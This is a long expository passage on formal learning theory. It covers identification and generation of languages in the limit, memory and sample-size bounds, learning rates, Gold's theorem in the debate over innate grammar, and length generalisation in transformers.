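Suppose the generator can query, once per step, whether a string of its choice belongs to the target. By querying every string in turn, it gets the same information an informant would provide, so stable generation is possible for every countable class. Mansouri and colleagues show that, with these queries, any class that can be generated can also be generated stably, even if the class is uncountable. Both are possible exactly when there is a countable list of infinite sets such that every language in the class has at least one of them as a subset.

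For the gap class, a list of two sets is enough, the odd numbers followed by the even numbers. The generator outputs the first set on the list that contains no string a query has shown to be outside the target. If the target is $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{5\}$, it outputs the odd numbers until it queries 5, and the even numbers from then on.

Certification remains difficult even when the learner can ask questions. The answer "no" about $i$ certifies the target $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$ when $\mathbb{N}$ is not in the class. But certification can fail when the class consists of $A = \{a_1, a_2, \ldots\}$ and, for every $j$, the set obtained from $A$ by replacing $a_j$ with another string $m_j$. If the target is $A$, each example or answer rules out at most one of the other languages. At any point, infinitely many of them are still possible, and only finitely many strings are certain to be valid.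 A learner can still identify this class without asking questions by guessing $A$ until some $m_j$ appears.

### Allowing several guesses

Generation cannot replace identification when the user needs a description of the language. A learner can instead output a list of $k$ guesses at each step, and it succeeds if every list from some step on contains a correct guess. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari proved in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* that this is possible exactly when the class is a union of $k$ identifiable classes. Given such a union, the learner runs one ordinary learner for each part. For the gap class, it outputs $\mathbb{N}$ and $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$, where $i$ is the smallest number not yet seen, but it can never determine which guess is right.

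Each additional guess makes more classes learnable. Suppose we add all sets that lack exactly two numbers to the gap class, and two identifiable classes $A$ and $B$ together cover the result. Let $A$ contain $\mathbb{N}$, and let $T$ be the tell-tale of $\mathbb{N}$ in $A$. No other set that contains $T$ can be in $A$, so $B$ contains $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$ and $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i,j\}$ for all different $i$ and $j$ outside $T$. But then $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$ has no tell-tale in $B$, for the same reason that $\mathbb{N}$ has none in the gap class, so $B$ is not identifiable. Two guesses are therefore not enough, but three are, with one for each possible number of gaps.

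By the same reasoning, no fixed number of guesses is enough for the class of sets that contain all but finitely many numbers. If $a^j$ stands for the number $j$, these sets are regular languages, so list identification also fails for the class of regular languages.

The characterisation can also be stated recursively. A class is identifiable with $k$ guesses if and only if each language $L$ in it has a finite subset $T$ such that the proper subsets of $L$ in the class that contain $T$ form a class identifiable with $k-1$ guesses. For $k = 1$, there must be no such proper subsets, which is Angluin's condition. The number of guesses a class requires therefore equals the number of rounds the tell-tale procedure used for local density takes to remove all its languages, so every class identifiable with a fixed number of guesses also allows local density 1/2 along a line.

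### Generating with little memory

All the generators so far can use every example they have seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a generator can succeed on every countable class of infinite languages even if it sees only the current example and does not know the step number. The result requires that the generator output sets rather than single strings and that no string appear infinitely often in the text.

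The strings are numbered, and $x$ is the number of the current example. The generator intersects those of the first $n$ languages that contain $x$, using the largest $n \leq x$ for which the intersection is infinite. In the gap class, the first $x$ languages are $\mathbb{N}, \mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}, \ldots, \mathbb{N}\setminus\{x-1\}$. They all contain $x$, so the output is their intersection, $\{x, x+1, \ldots\}$, which is valid for the target $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$ when $x > i$.

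In general, the output is valid whenever $n$ reaches the target's position on the list. Only finitely many strings can keep $n$ below that position, because the languages up to that position have only finitely many finite intersections. If the text could repeat one of these strings forever, it could cause infinitely many mistakes.

Memory matters more for coverage. For a class of $k$ languages, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues measure the share of the target that the output set covers at infinitely many steps. The best guarantee without memory is

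$$1 \Big/ \binom{k-1}{\lfloor (k-1)/2 \rfloor},$$

which is 1/6 for five languages. Remembering the last million examples would not improve it, because the text can separate informative examples with longer blocks of uninformative ones. A generator that chooses which examples to keep does better. For five languages, one stored example raises the guarantee to at least 1/3, two to at least 1/2, and three to 1.

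A generator that remembers only its last guess can fail on just three languages. Let $R$ be an infinite set that does not contain $a$, $b$ or $c$, and let

$$L_1 = R \cup \{a,b\},\quad L_2 = R \cup \{a,c\},\quad L_3 = R \cup \{b,c\}.$$

Suppose the generator must always output one of these three languages. None is a subset of another, so it has to settle on the target itself. Two texts that lead to the same guess and then continue identically produce the same guesses from then on, which leads to a contradiction:

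1. The guesses after $a$ alone, $b$ alone and $c$ alone must all differ. For example, if $c$ and then all of $R$ follow, the target is $L_2$ after $a$ but $L_3$ after $b$.
2. These three guesses use up all the possibilities, so the generator's initial guess equals one of them. By symmetry, suppose it is the guess after $a$. The generator then cannot tell whether it has seen $a$, so its guess after $a, b$ is the same as after $b$, and its guess after $a, c$ is the same as after $c$.
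3. The guess after $b, c$ must differ from both of these, since $R$ could follow in all three cases and the targets differ. It is therefore the initial guess.
4. If $b$ now appears again, the generator makes the same guess as after $b$ alone, and so the same as after $a, b$. If $R$ follows, it ends with the same guess for $L_3$ as for $L_1$.

The failure comes from the required form of the output as much as from the lack of memory. A generator that may output other sets can always output $R$ and never be wrong. A generator that outputs strings can encode the whole history in its latest output, so the memory limit no longer restricts it.

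The failure also disappears if the guess may differ from the target in finitely many strings. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues proved that a learner that remembers only its last guess can meet this weaker goal for every finite class of infinite languages. The learner lists the languages so that L comes before L′ whenever L′ contains all but finitely many strings of L and infinitely many strings outside L. It then moves one place down the list whenever an example contradicts its guess.

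### What follows for language models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that producing valid new text does not, in principle, require any statistical regularity in the data, but they do not suggest that developers should ignore such regularities. They also extend the theorem to generators that must continue a given prompt, provided that the prompt has arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language.

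The theorem does not explain why current models work well. It holds for every countable class, and in the gap class a generator can satisfy it just by naming large numbers, so satisfying it does not distinguish a fluent model from a trivial one. The results on breadth are more informative, because they show that some conflict between avoiding invalid output and covering the language is unavoidable in the worst case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare invalid output with hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but invalid output, and poor coverage with mode collapse, in which its outputs lose variety.

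Several idealisations limit this comparison. The theorem assumes that the generator's list of candidate languages includes the target and that every string is either valid or invalid. If "valid" means "true", the theorem applies only when all the training examples are true. The text must also eventually include every valid string, although Kleinberg and Wei's *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* relaxes this requirement. If the examples cover only a fraction $\alpha$ of the target, a generator can still guarantee density $\alpha/2$.

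Mansouri and colleagues motivate certification with the decision to stop training and release a model, which developers base on measured performance. But for a class such as the sets $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$, no finite amount of positive data can certify a generator, even one that has already settled on the right language.

A deployed model's outputs may also end up in later training data, a situation known as *replay*. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026), a library of computer-checked proofs from this field, transfers the three-language memory example to replay. Three languages are again enough to defeat a deterministic generator that must always answer with a language from the class.

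## Moving from limit results to finite random samples

The main objection to limit theorems is that they assume an endless text, while a user has only a finite sample. A learner that will eventually succeed may be wrong on the first million examples. The theorems also allow the examples to come in the least helpful order, although real data rarely come from an adversary. If the examples are random, we can ask how likely a learner is to be right after $n$ of them. The answer depends on what the learner may assume about the probabilities.

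### What random sampling changes

Suppose the learner receives independent draws from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings of the target. *On the Limits of Language Generation* calls such a distribution *valid* for the target. With probability one, every string of the target eventually appears, so the sample is a text. A learner that identifies a class from text therefore identifies it from such draws.

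Random sampling does not make more classes identifiable, as Angluin showed in a 1988 technical report, even though the texts that defeat a learner in Gold's proof could have probability zero. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation*, she proved that if a class is not identifiable from text, then for every learner there is a valid distribution on which it fails to settle on a correct hypothesis with probability at least 1/3. The same paper strengthens her result by showing that, with probability at least 1/3, the learner guesses wrong languages infinitely often, so allowing it to switch between correct hypotheses would not help.

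Gold's family, which consists of $L_0 = \{a, a^2, a^3, \ldots\}$ and its initial segments $L_j$, shows how a distribution can replace the adversary. Suppose a learner's chance of error tends to zero on every $L_j$ with $j \geq 1$.

1. Give $a$ probability 1. The target is then $L_1$, so at some sample size $n_1$ the learner guesses $L_1$ with probability at least 0.9.
2. Move a tiny probability to $a^2$, so small that $a^2$ is unlikely to appear in the first $n_1$ draws. The target is now $L_2$, so at some larger sample size $n_2$ the learner guesses $L_2$ with probability at least 0.9.
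3. Move a still smaller probability to $a^3$, and continue in the same way.

The resulting distribution is valid for $L_0$. If the probabilities shrink fast enough, a sample of size $n_j$ has probability at least 0.9 of containing no string longer than $a^j$, so the learner guesses $L_j$ with probability at least 0.8. Its chance of error on $L_0$ therefore does not tend to zero.

This construction chooses the distribution after the learner is fixed. If the learner knows in advance how rare a string in the language can be, a string's absence from the sample is evidence that the language does not contain it. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, describe a simple learner that uses a computable lower bound on the probability of each string in each language.

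For Gold's family, suppose the learner knows that $a^j$ has probability $2^{-j}$ if the target is $L_0$. It guesses $L_j$ if the longest string so far is $a^j$ and it has read at least $(j+1)2^{j+1}$ examples, and it guesses $L_0$ otherwise. If the target is $L_j$, the learner eventually guesses $L_j$ and keeps that guess. If the target is $L_0$, it wrongly guesses $L_j$ only if $a^{j+1}$ is missing from that many draws, which has probability at most $e^{-(j+1)}$. For $j = 10$, the learner needs 22,528 examples before it can guess $L_{10}$, and the probability that it does so wrongly is at most about one in 60,000. These probabilities have a finite sum over all $j$, so with probability one the learner guesses only finitely many wrong languages, and it drops each of them when a longer string appears. It therefore identifies Gold's family with probability one, although no learner can identify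 that family from every text.

### A learner that stops with a chosen confidence

A learner may converge on random examples without being able to signal that it has converged. *Stochastic Finite Learning of the Pattern Languages* (Rossmanith and Zeugmann, 2001) addresses this problem for Angluin's pattern languages with a *stochastic finite learner*, which receives a number $\delta$, decides how many examples to read, outputs one hypothesis and stops. The hypothesis must be exactly correct with probability at least $1-\delta$.

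Their learner builds on an algorithm by Steffen Lange and Rolf Wiehagen that uses only the current hypothesis and the newest example. It ignores an example longer than its hypothesis, and a shorter example replaces the hypothesis. If the lengths are equal, the algorithm keeps the symbols that agree and puts variables where they differ, using the same variable wherever the same pair of symbols recurs. For the pattern $0x_01$, a run might begin as follows:

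| Example | Comparison with the hypothesis | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 | (first example) | 0101 |
| 001 | shorter | 001 |
| 00011 | longer | 001 |
| 011 | same length, second symbol differs | $0x_01$ |

The algorithm never checks whether a pattern produces a given string, which is an NP-complete problem, so each step is fast.

Only the shortest strings of the language matter for convergence. Let $k \geq 1$ be the number of variables in the target pattern, $\alpha$ the probability that a random replacement for a variable is a single letter, and $\beta$ the probability that two such letters are the same. An example is one of the shortest strings with probability $\alpha^k$. The algorithm needs enough of these strings to show that each variable varies and that no two variables always agree. Rossmanith and Zeugmann prove that the expected number of examples until convergence is at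 most

$$\alpha^{-k}\left(\frac{2\ln k + 3}{\ln(1/\beta)} + 2\right).$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, this is about 76 examples for three variables and about 13,300 for ten.

Long delays are rare because the algorithm is conservative and partially set-driven, two restrictions from earlier sections. An average alone would not guarantee this. Let $m$ be a sample size at which the algorithm has converged with probability at least 1/2, and divide the data into blocks of $m$ examples. Each block alone would make the algorithm converge with probability at least 1/2. Since order does not matter and the algorithm keeps a correct hypothesis, one successful block anywhere is enough. The probability that $t$ blocks all fail is at most $2^{-t}$.

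The stopping learner computes the bound on the expected number of examples and reads $2\lceil \log_2(1/\delta) \rceil$ times that many. In the three-variable example, a learner given the number of variables reads about 1,060 examples for a failure probability of 1% and about 3,040 for one in a million. A learner not given the number of variables uses the length of its current hypothesis instead. This is safe because the hypothesis is never shorter than the target pattern, but it may require far more data.

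The learner must know a positive lower bound on $\alpha$ and an upper bound below 1 on $\beta$. Rossmanith and Zeugmann acknowledge that the shortest examples may never occur in some applications, such as learning data structures, and that their method does not handle noise. Standard PAC learning needs no such knowledge of the distribution, but it cannot be used here because it uses one sample size for all targets, which requires a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of strings that the languages in a class can label in every possible way, and it is infinite even for patterns with one variable.

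### Three learning rates

PAC learning requires one error bound to hold for all distributions. Bousquet and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic, because in practice the data source stays the same while the sample grows, so they let the bound depend on the distribution. Their learner receives random labelled examples, and its error is the probability that it mislabels a new one.

Suppose a learner is unsure only about one string, which has probability $\varepsilon$. The string is still missing after $n$ draws with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so the expected error is at most $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, this bound falls exponentially as $n$ grows. After 1,000 draws, it is about 0.0000004 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but still about 0.0004 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. For each $n$, the worst choice of $\varepsilon$ is close to $1/n$, so the worst case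 over all distributions falls only in proportion to $1/n$.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that every class with at least three members has one of three best possible rates:

| Best rate | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $e^{-n}$ | The sets $\{x \leq z\}$ of natural numbers | No infinite Littlestone tree |
| Linear, $1/n$ | The sets $\{x \leq z\}$ of real numbers | An infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree |
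| Arbitrarily slow | All measurable sets of real numbers | An infinite VCL tree |

A *VCL tree* is like a Littlestone tree, but each node contains one string at the first level, two at the second, three at the third and so on, and every combination of membership answers must be possible. In the third row, a learner can still make its error tend to zero on every distribution. But for any rate, however slow, every learner has some distribution on which its error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

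The guarantee resembles Gold's in the order of its quantifiers:

| Model | Order of choices |
|---|---|
| Identification in the limit | One learner; then any target and text; then a step $n_0$ after which the learner is right |
| Universal learning at rate $R$ | One learner; then any distribution; then constants $C, c > 0$ such that the expected error is at most $C \cdot R(cn)$ for all $n$ |
| PAC learning | One learner and one error bound; then any distribution |

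In universal learning, the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution, just as $n_0$ may depend on the text. An exponential rate therefore describes the shape of the learning curve, but a user can't calculate from it alone how many examples to collect.

The weaker guarantee covers some classes that PAC learning does not. One example divides the natural numbers into blocks of size one, two, three and so on, and allows the target to be any subset of a single block. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. But the first positive example determines the block, which leaves finitely many candidates, and the class has an exponential rate.

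### Rates for identification and generation

*On the Limits of Language Generation* applies the same approach to random positive examples. After $n$ examples, the identification error is the probability that the hypothesis is not exactly the target, and the generation error is the probability that the output is not a new string from the target.

| Task and class | Rate |
|---|---|
| Identification, if the class is identifiable from text | $e^{-g(n)}$ for any chosen $g$ that grows more slowly than $n$ |
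| Identification, if it is not | None: every learner's error fails to tend to zero on some distribution |
| Generation, for any countable class of infinite languages | $e^{-n}$ |

If two languages share a string, a learner's probability of error cannot fall faster than exponentially in the number of examples $n$ for both languages. For example, if the string has probability 1/2 under both, then with probability $2^{-n}$ all $n$ examples are copies of it, and the learner cannot tell the languages apart.

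To achieve the rate in the first row, the learner divides the sample into batches, runs a limit learner on each, and takes a majority vote on the language. If each batch is long enough to give the right answer with probability well above 1/2, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of batches. The batch length needed depends on the unknown target and distribution, and the learner cannot tell from positive examples when a guess is right. It must therefore make the batches grow slowly with $n$, which makes the rate slightly worse than exponential. With labelled examples, an exactly exponential rate is possible.

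Voting does not work for generation, because different batches can produce different valid strings, and a vote on languages would favour ones that are too large. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator achieves the exponential rate without voting. Suppose the target is $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{4\}$ and the list is $\mathbb{N}, \mathbb{N}\setminus\{1\}, \mathbb{N}\setminus\{2\}, \ldots$. Once 1, 2 and 3 have appeared, every output is valid. If each of these numbers has probability 1/10, the chance that at least one is still missing after 100 draws is at most $3 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00008.

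Validity and coverage still conflict when examples are drawn at random. Kalavasis and colleagues show that their conditions for exact and approximate breadth also apply in this setting.

### Sample sizes for generation

For a finite class of infinite languages, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for a generator, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies how large that number must be. It uses a criterion from Arenas and colleagues, by which $m$ examples are enough exactly when no group of languages in the class has a finite intersection containing $m$ or more strings. Otherwise the text could begin with that whole intersection, and no new string would be guaranteed to belong to the target.

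Suppose there are $c$ regular languages, each recognised by an automaton with at most $s$ states. An automaton for their intersection needs at most $s^c$ states. If the intersection is finite, no accepted string can lead through the same state twice, so every accepted string has fewer than $s^c$ letters. Counting all strings of this length gives the bound on the intersection's size. The bound is much smaller for *partially ordered* languages, which have automata whose only cycles are loops from a state to itself.

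The table gives the upper bounds for an alphabet of two letters, with numbers for three languages and four states each.

| Setting | Regular languages | Partially ordered languages |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2^{s^c}$, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | $2^{c(s-1)+1}$, or 1,024 |
| Up to $k$ false examples | $kc$ more, so 15 more for $k = 5$ | $kc$ more, so 1,039 for $k = 5$ |
| With a prompt to continue | Unchanged | Unchanged |
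| With $f$ questions about the target | $2^{s^{c-f}}$, or 65,536 for $f = 1$ | $2^{(c-f)(s-1)+1}$, or 128 for $f = 1$ |

A few false examples therefore make learning only slightly harder, while a single truthful answer can make it much easier. These are worst-case upper bounds, and the known lower bounds match only some of their terms.

For context-free languages, no computable bound exists in any of these settings. From any program that halts after $t$ steps, one can construct two grammars whose languages share exactly $2^t$ strings. A computable bound would therefore make the halting problem decidable.

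The bounds count distinct strings. A random sample contains repetitions, so the number of draws still depends on the distribution.

### Does Gold's theorem show that grammar is innate?

Some linguists and philosophers have used Gold's theorem to argue that children are born with knowledge of grammar. Children hear sentences of their language but receive little reliable correction, so their data resemble a text. If the possible languages include all regular languages, no learner can identify every one of them from text. Since children do learn their language, the argument concludes that innate knowledge must exclude most of the possibilities in advance. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (Clark, 2001) discusses this as an a priori version of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The poverty of the stimulus is the main argument for the view of Noam Chomsky, Steven Pinker and others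 that children have innate knowledge specific to language.

One reply is that the class of possible human languages may be restricted without any innate grammar. Gold's theorem applies to classes that contain every finite language and at least one infinite language, and human languages need not form such a class. Lange and colleagues describe research on restricted classes such as the pattern languages and Angluin's $k$-reversible languages, a subclass of the regular languages. General limits on memory or processing could also restrict the class. The theorem is equally consistent with these explanations and with innate grammar. If a child only had to set thirty yes-or-no parameters, there would be about a billion possible languages. That class would be identifiable, but so is every other finite class.

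Another reply appeals to statistical evidence. Clark argues that if an *ergodic* random process produces the sentences (roughly, one whose long-run frequencies settle down), almost all linguistically interesting classes are identifiable with probability one. His discussion includes Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969). Clark calls the assumption quite weak, but independent draws satisfy it, and Angluin's 1988 theorem shows that independent draws are not enough if any valid distribution is possible. The reply therefore needs a further restriction on the source, for example to a fixed list of probabilistic grammars. A learner could then compare the observed frequencies with those each grammar predicts. This restricts the probabilities in advance instead of the languages, and whether children's experience satisfies the restriction is an empirical question.

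Adults may also make children's data easier to learn from than a text, by correcting children indirectly or presenting sentences in a helpful order. If an adult presented every sentence of the language in order of length, a learner could infer that any skipped sentence was outside it. Real speech is nothing like this, but it may still contain some information about which sentences are outside the language. An orderly presentation alone is not enough, since Gold's theorem also holds when a computer program produces the text.

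Clark built algorithms that learn word classes, word forms and a context-free grammar from language data. The grammar was learned from text in which each word already had a grammatical label. He concludes that the evidence does not support the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. His algorithms show that a learner can recover some grammatical structure without innate grammar, but they do not show that children learn this way.

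The argument shows only that a learner cannot be guaranteed to identify every language in a rich class from positive examples without some restriction on the languages or the data. It does not establish that the restriction is innate or specific to grammar. The theorem also requires the learner to identify the whole language exactly, whereas a child can produce new sentences without doing so.

### Five questions about a limit theorem

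Before applying a limit theorem to a practical problem, an analyst can ask:

- **Which data does it assume?** Gold's family is unidentifiable from text, but identifiable from labelled examples, or from random ones with known lower bounds on their probabilities.
- **Which class does it cover?** A negative result for all regular languages does not apply to every subclass, and a positive result for a class may fail after the addition of one language.
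- **What may the required number of examples depend on?** *Generation through the lens of learning theory* distinguishes bounds that depend only on the class, on the target as well, or also on the order of the examples. For the gap class, a generator that always names a number above the largest one seen needs at most $i$ distinct examples when the target is $\mathbb{N}\setminus\{i\}$. This holds for every order, but no single number works for all $i$.
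- **Does the learner have to be computable?** The same paper proves that every countable class of infinite languages has a generator whose bound depends only on the target. Charikar and Pabbaraju showed that no generator can achieve this for all such classes if it can only test whether particular strings belong to particular languages.
- **Does it give a rate, and are the constants known?** The stopping pattern learner can compute its sample size from known bounds on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A universal exponential rate does not provide a sample size unless one also knows the constants for the distribution at hand.

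## Applying the framework to neural networks that must handle longer inputs

Developers often want neural networks to work on longer inputs than those in the training data, an ability researchers call *length generalisation*. A network trained on five-digit addition may fit its training data perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers. PAC learning does not cover this failure, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats length generalisation as a version of Gold's problem.

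### From five digits to six

Suppose one rule is ordinary addition, and another adds only the last five digits of each number. The second rule gives 23,457 for 123,456 + 1. The two rules agree on all ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits, so even training data containing all of these pairs cannot show which rule is right. Including six-digit pairs in the data refutes the second rule, but not a third that adds only the last six digits.

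At every training length, at least one rule of this kind fits the data. A learner can still succeed if it prefers ordinary addition to such rules, for example because addition has a shorter description. It then identifies addition in the limit from an informant that presents labelled inputs in order of length.

Yang, Li and colleagues allow other orders too. A *hierarchy* is a growing sequence of finite sets of inputs $X_1 \subset X_2 \subset \cdots$ that together contain every input. At level $n$, the learner receives the correct label of every input in $X_n$. It has identified the target by level $N$ if its hypotheses at level $N$ and every later level are correct on all inputs. Gold's informant is the case where each level adds one input.

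### Four guarantees

How many levels a learner needs may depend on the target, on the hierarchy, on both or on neither. For an infinite set of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a learner that need not be computable, the conditions are:

| The required level may depend on | When a learner can guarantee it |
|---|---|
| The target and the hierarchy | The class is countable |
| The hierarchy only | The class is finite |
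| The target only | Never, if the class has more than two rules |
| Neither | Never, if the class has more than two rules |

Identification by enumeration gives the first guarantee for any countable class. Conversely, a successful learner must output each target after some finite labelled sample. There are only countably many such samples, so no learner can succeed on an uncountable class.

The second guarantee requires the labels at one fixed level to already distinguish every pair of rules in the class. A finite set of inputs has only finitely many possible labellings, so the class must be finite.

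An example shows why the last two guarantees fail. Suppose the class contains three sets: all positive integers, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4. If the hierarchy reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on, the labels of 1 and 2 identify the target. If it reveals a million odd numbers first, those numbers have the same labels whether the target is the multiples of 2 or the multiples of 4. So nobody can name a sufficient level before knowing the hierarchy.

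The same problem arises for any three rules on infinitely many inputs. At least two of the three give the same label on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs, and a hierarchy can begin with arbitrarily many of these. A class of two rules avoids the problem if they agree on only finitely many inputs. For example, the rules for even and odd numbers disagree on every input, so one label is enough to tell them apart.

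### No free lunch across hierarchies

Yang, Li and colleagues restate this as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any class with more than two rules and any number $M$, there is a hierarchy in which every learner needs more than $M$ levels on some target. A second version covers infinite classes divided by complexity, such as programs grouped by length. For each complexity $s$, a fixed hierarchy has a level that is enough for all rules of complexity at most $s$. But for any growth rate, there is a hierarchy in which this level grows faster with $s$.

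A bound on training length therefore applies when examples are ordered by input length. It does not apply to training on short proofs and testing on long ones, even with the same network architecture.

The dependence remains even if we accept a small error. Suppose that 10% of the test probability lies on multiples of 2 that are not multiples of 4, such as 2, 6 and 10. A learner that has seen only odd numbers then has an error of at least 5% on one of the two targets, whatever it guesses.

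These hierarchies describe worst cases, which can involve orders of examples that nobody would use in teaching, such as a million odd numbers to teach divisibility. The theorem doesn't establish how well a learner does under a sensible order, but it does mean that a guarantee has to specify the order.

Learning from positive examples alone can sometimes avoid the problem. Let each target be a straight line $y = at + b$, where $a$, $b$ and $t$ are natural numbers. Two different lines share at most one point, so any two points on the target identify it. An informant could delay identification by first presenting points that lie on neither of two candidate lines, but a text contains only points on the target. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed number of positive examples is enough exactly when there is a limit on how many positive examples two different targets can share.

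### Identifying an algorithm with a sequence of transformers

A *transformer* is the kind of neural network behind most language models. It processes a string in layers. In each layer, units called *attention heads* collect information from earlier positions, weighting some more than others. Many transformers also add a learned vector, called a *positional encoding*, to each position so that the network can use the order of the symbols. A network with these vectors has a maximum input length, so no single such network can compute a rule on strings of every length.

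Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, therefore study an endless sequence of transformers $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$, where $T_n$ accepts strings of up to $n$ symbols. Their idealised inference procedure chooses $T_n$ as follows:

1. Consider all transformers for length $n$ that match the target on every string of length at most $n/2$.
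2. Give each a complexity score $R$, which adds up its number of layers and heads, its numerical precision, measures of the size of its weights, and a penalty for attention between distant positions that depends on position alone.
3. Choose one whose score is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible.

The question is whether $T_n$ eventually matches the target on strings up to length $n$, twice the length it was fitted to.

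To answer this question, Huang and colleagues define a *Limit Transformer*, a mathematical object that is never trained and accepts strings of any length. Its positional encodings must repeat after a fixed period. It may adjust attention according to the distance between two positions, but only up to some fixed distance.

**Theorem (Huang and colleagues).** The following are equivalent for a target $f$:

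- Some Limit Transformer of this kind computes $f$ on all strings.
- The procedure produces transformers whose scores $R(T_n)$ stay below a fixed limit, and from some $n$ on, every $T_n$ matches $f$ on all strings of length at most $n$.

The procedure can settle on one algorithm but never on one network, since $T_{100}$ and $T_{101}$ have different numbers of positional encodings. Each $T_n$ corresponds to a Limit Transformer, and the bound on $R$ restricts the Limit Transformer's layers, precision and effective width so that only finitely many candidates are possible. Any candidate that makes an error at some length is eventually ruled out, so after finitely many lengths, only those that are correct at every length remain.

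Huang and colleagues describe this as convergence to a single underlying algorithm, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses nearly the same words. But the argument also allows the procedure to alternate forever between several correct algorithms, as a vacillatory learner does, if their scores are almost equal. The theorem would still hold because these algorithms all compute the same function.

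### Which tasks have such an algorithm

One can show that a task has a Limit Transformer by writing a program for it in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count the earlier positions that have a given property and compare the counts. One such program accepts strings with more $a$s than $b$s.

Huang and colleagues use a limit on communication to show that no Limit Transformer can perform certain tasks. Suppose Alice knows the first $N$ symbols of a string and Bob knows the last $N$. If a Limit Transformer performs the task, Alice can send Bob about $C \log N$ bits, for some constant $C$, and Bob can then compute everything the transformer does on his half. Checking whether two binary halves are identical requires Alice to send $N$ bits, which is more than $C \log N$ when $N$ is large, so no Limit Transformer can do it. The same argument shows that no Limit Transformer can copy arbitrary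 strings or add $n$-digit numbers.

For addition, the scores in the inference procedure must therefore grow without limit. A model may still succeed at a particular ratio of test to training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned 15-digit addition but could not add 20-digit numbers. Training on 30-digit numbers, however, was enough for adding 60-digit numbers. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) considers an extended kind of Limit Transformer. It proves that if no transformer of this kind computes the target, there is a schedule of growing training lengths under which infinitely many of the resulting transformers fail.

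### Testing the prediction on trained networks

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers from scratch on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They used strings of length up to 50 for training, and tested the networks separately on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. A test string counted as correct only if the network was right at every output position, so random guessing on the regular languages would score close to zero. They chose the training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, and treated only lengths 101 to 150 as a test of length generalisation.

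C-RASP programs exist for 13 of the regular languages, and provably none exists for the other 4. The trained networks generalised to the longest strings on the 13 and failed on the 4. One of the 4 is the language of strings over $a$, $b$ and $e$ whose last letter other than $e$ is $b$. An automaton needs only two states to recognise it, but a transformer has to find the most recent $a$ or $b$ at any distance. Results on the algorithmic tasks also matched the prediction. The networks generalised on copying when no symbol was repeated, but had difficulty when symbols could repeat.

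C-RASP predicted these results much better than the usual measures of a language's complexity. But the theorem covers only the idealised procedure, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether a network could in principle generalise to longer inputs on a task that has no C-RASP program.

### The simplest rule that fits

The theorem does not specify how long the training strings must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies this question using a learner called the *minimum-complexity interpolator*. It receives all strings up to length $N$ with their labels and outputs the simplest description that fits them. This is identification by enumeration with the hypotheses listed in order of complexity.

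Let $N(c)$ be the smallest length such that any two different rules of complexity at most $c$ disagree on some string no longer than that. Chen and colleagues call it the *length complexity*, and show that the interpolator achieves the best possible training length:

- With shorter strings, some two rules of complexity at most $c$ have identical training data, so every learner fails on at least one of them.
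- With all strings up to length $N(c)$, the data refute every wrong rule that is as simple as the target or simpler, so the interpolator outputs a correct description.

The length $N(c)$ is finite if only finitely many descriptions have complexity at most $c$. A user who wants to know when to stop collecting data also needs to compute $N(c)$, or at least an upper bound on it.

Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound on $N(c)$ exists if and only if a procedure can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule.

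Given a bound, the procedure can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule by comparing them on all strings up to that length. Conversely, given the procedure, one can go through all pairs of descriptions of complexity at most $c$, discard the equivalent pairs, and, for each remaining pair, search for the shortest string on which the two descriptions disagree. The length of the longest string found is $N(c)$.

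No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars are equivalent, even when both are linear, meaning that each rewriting rule introduces at most one further symbol to rewrite. A learner can identify these languages in the limit from an informant, but no computable function of the grammar's size gives a sufficient training length. Where such a function exists, a learner that knows an upper bound on the target's complexity can wait for enough data and then make a single, final guess, as in finite identification.

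### Two automata with five states

For finite automata, complexity is the number of states, and two inequivalent automata with $n$ states each disagree on some string of length at most $2n-2$.

To see why, we pool the $2n$ states of both automata and divide them into accepting and non-accepting groups. We then repeatedly split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same letter. After $k$ rounds, two states are in different groups exactly when some string of length at most $k$ leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection. We start with two groups, and each round adds at least one until nothing changes. There can be at most $2n$ groups, so the process ends after at most $2n-2$ rounds. If the two starting states are still in the same group, the automata are equivalent.

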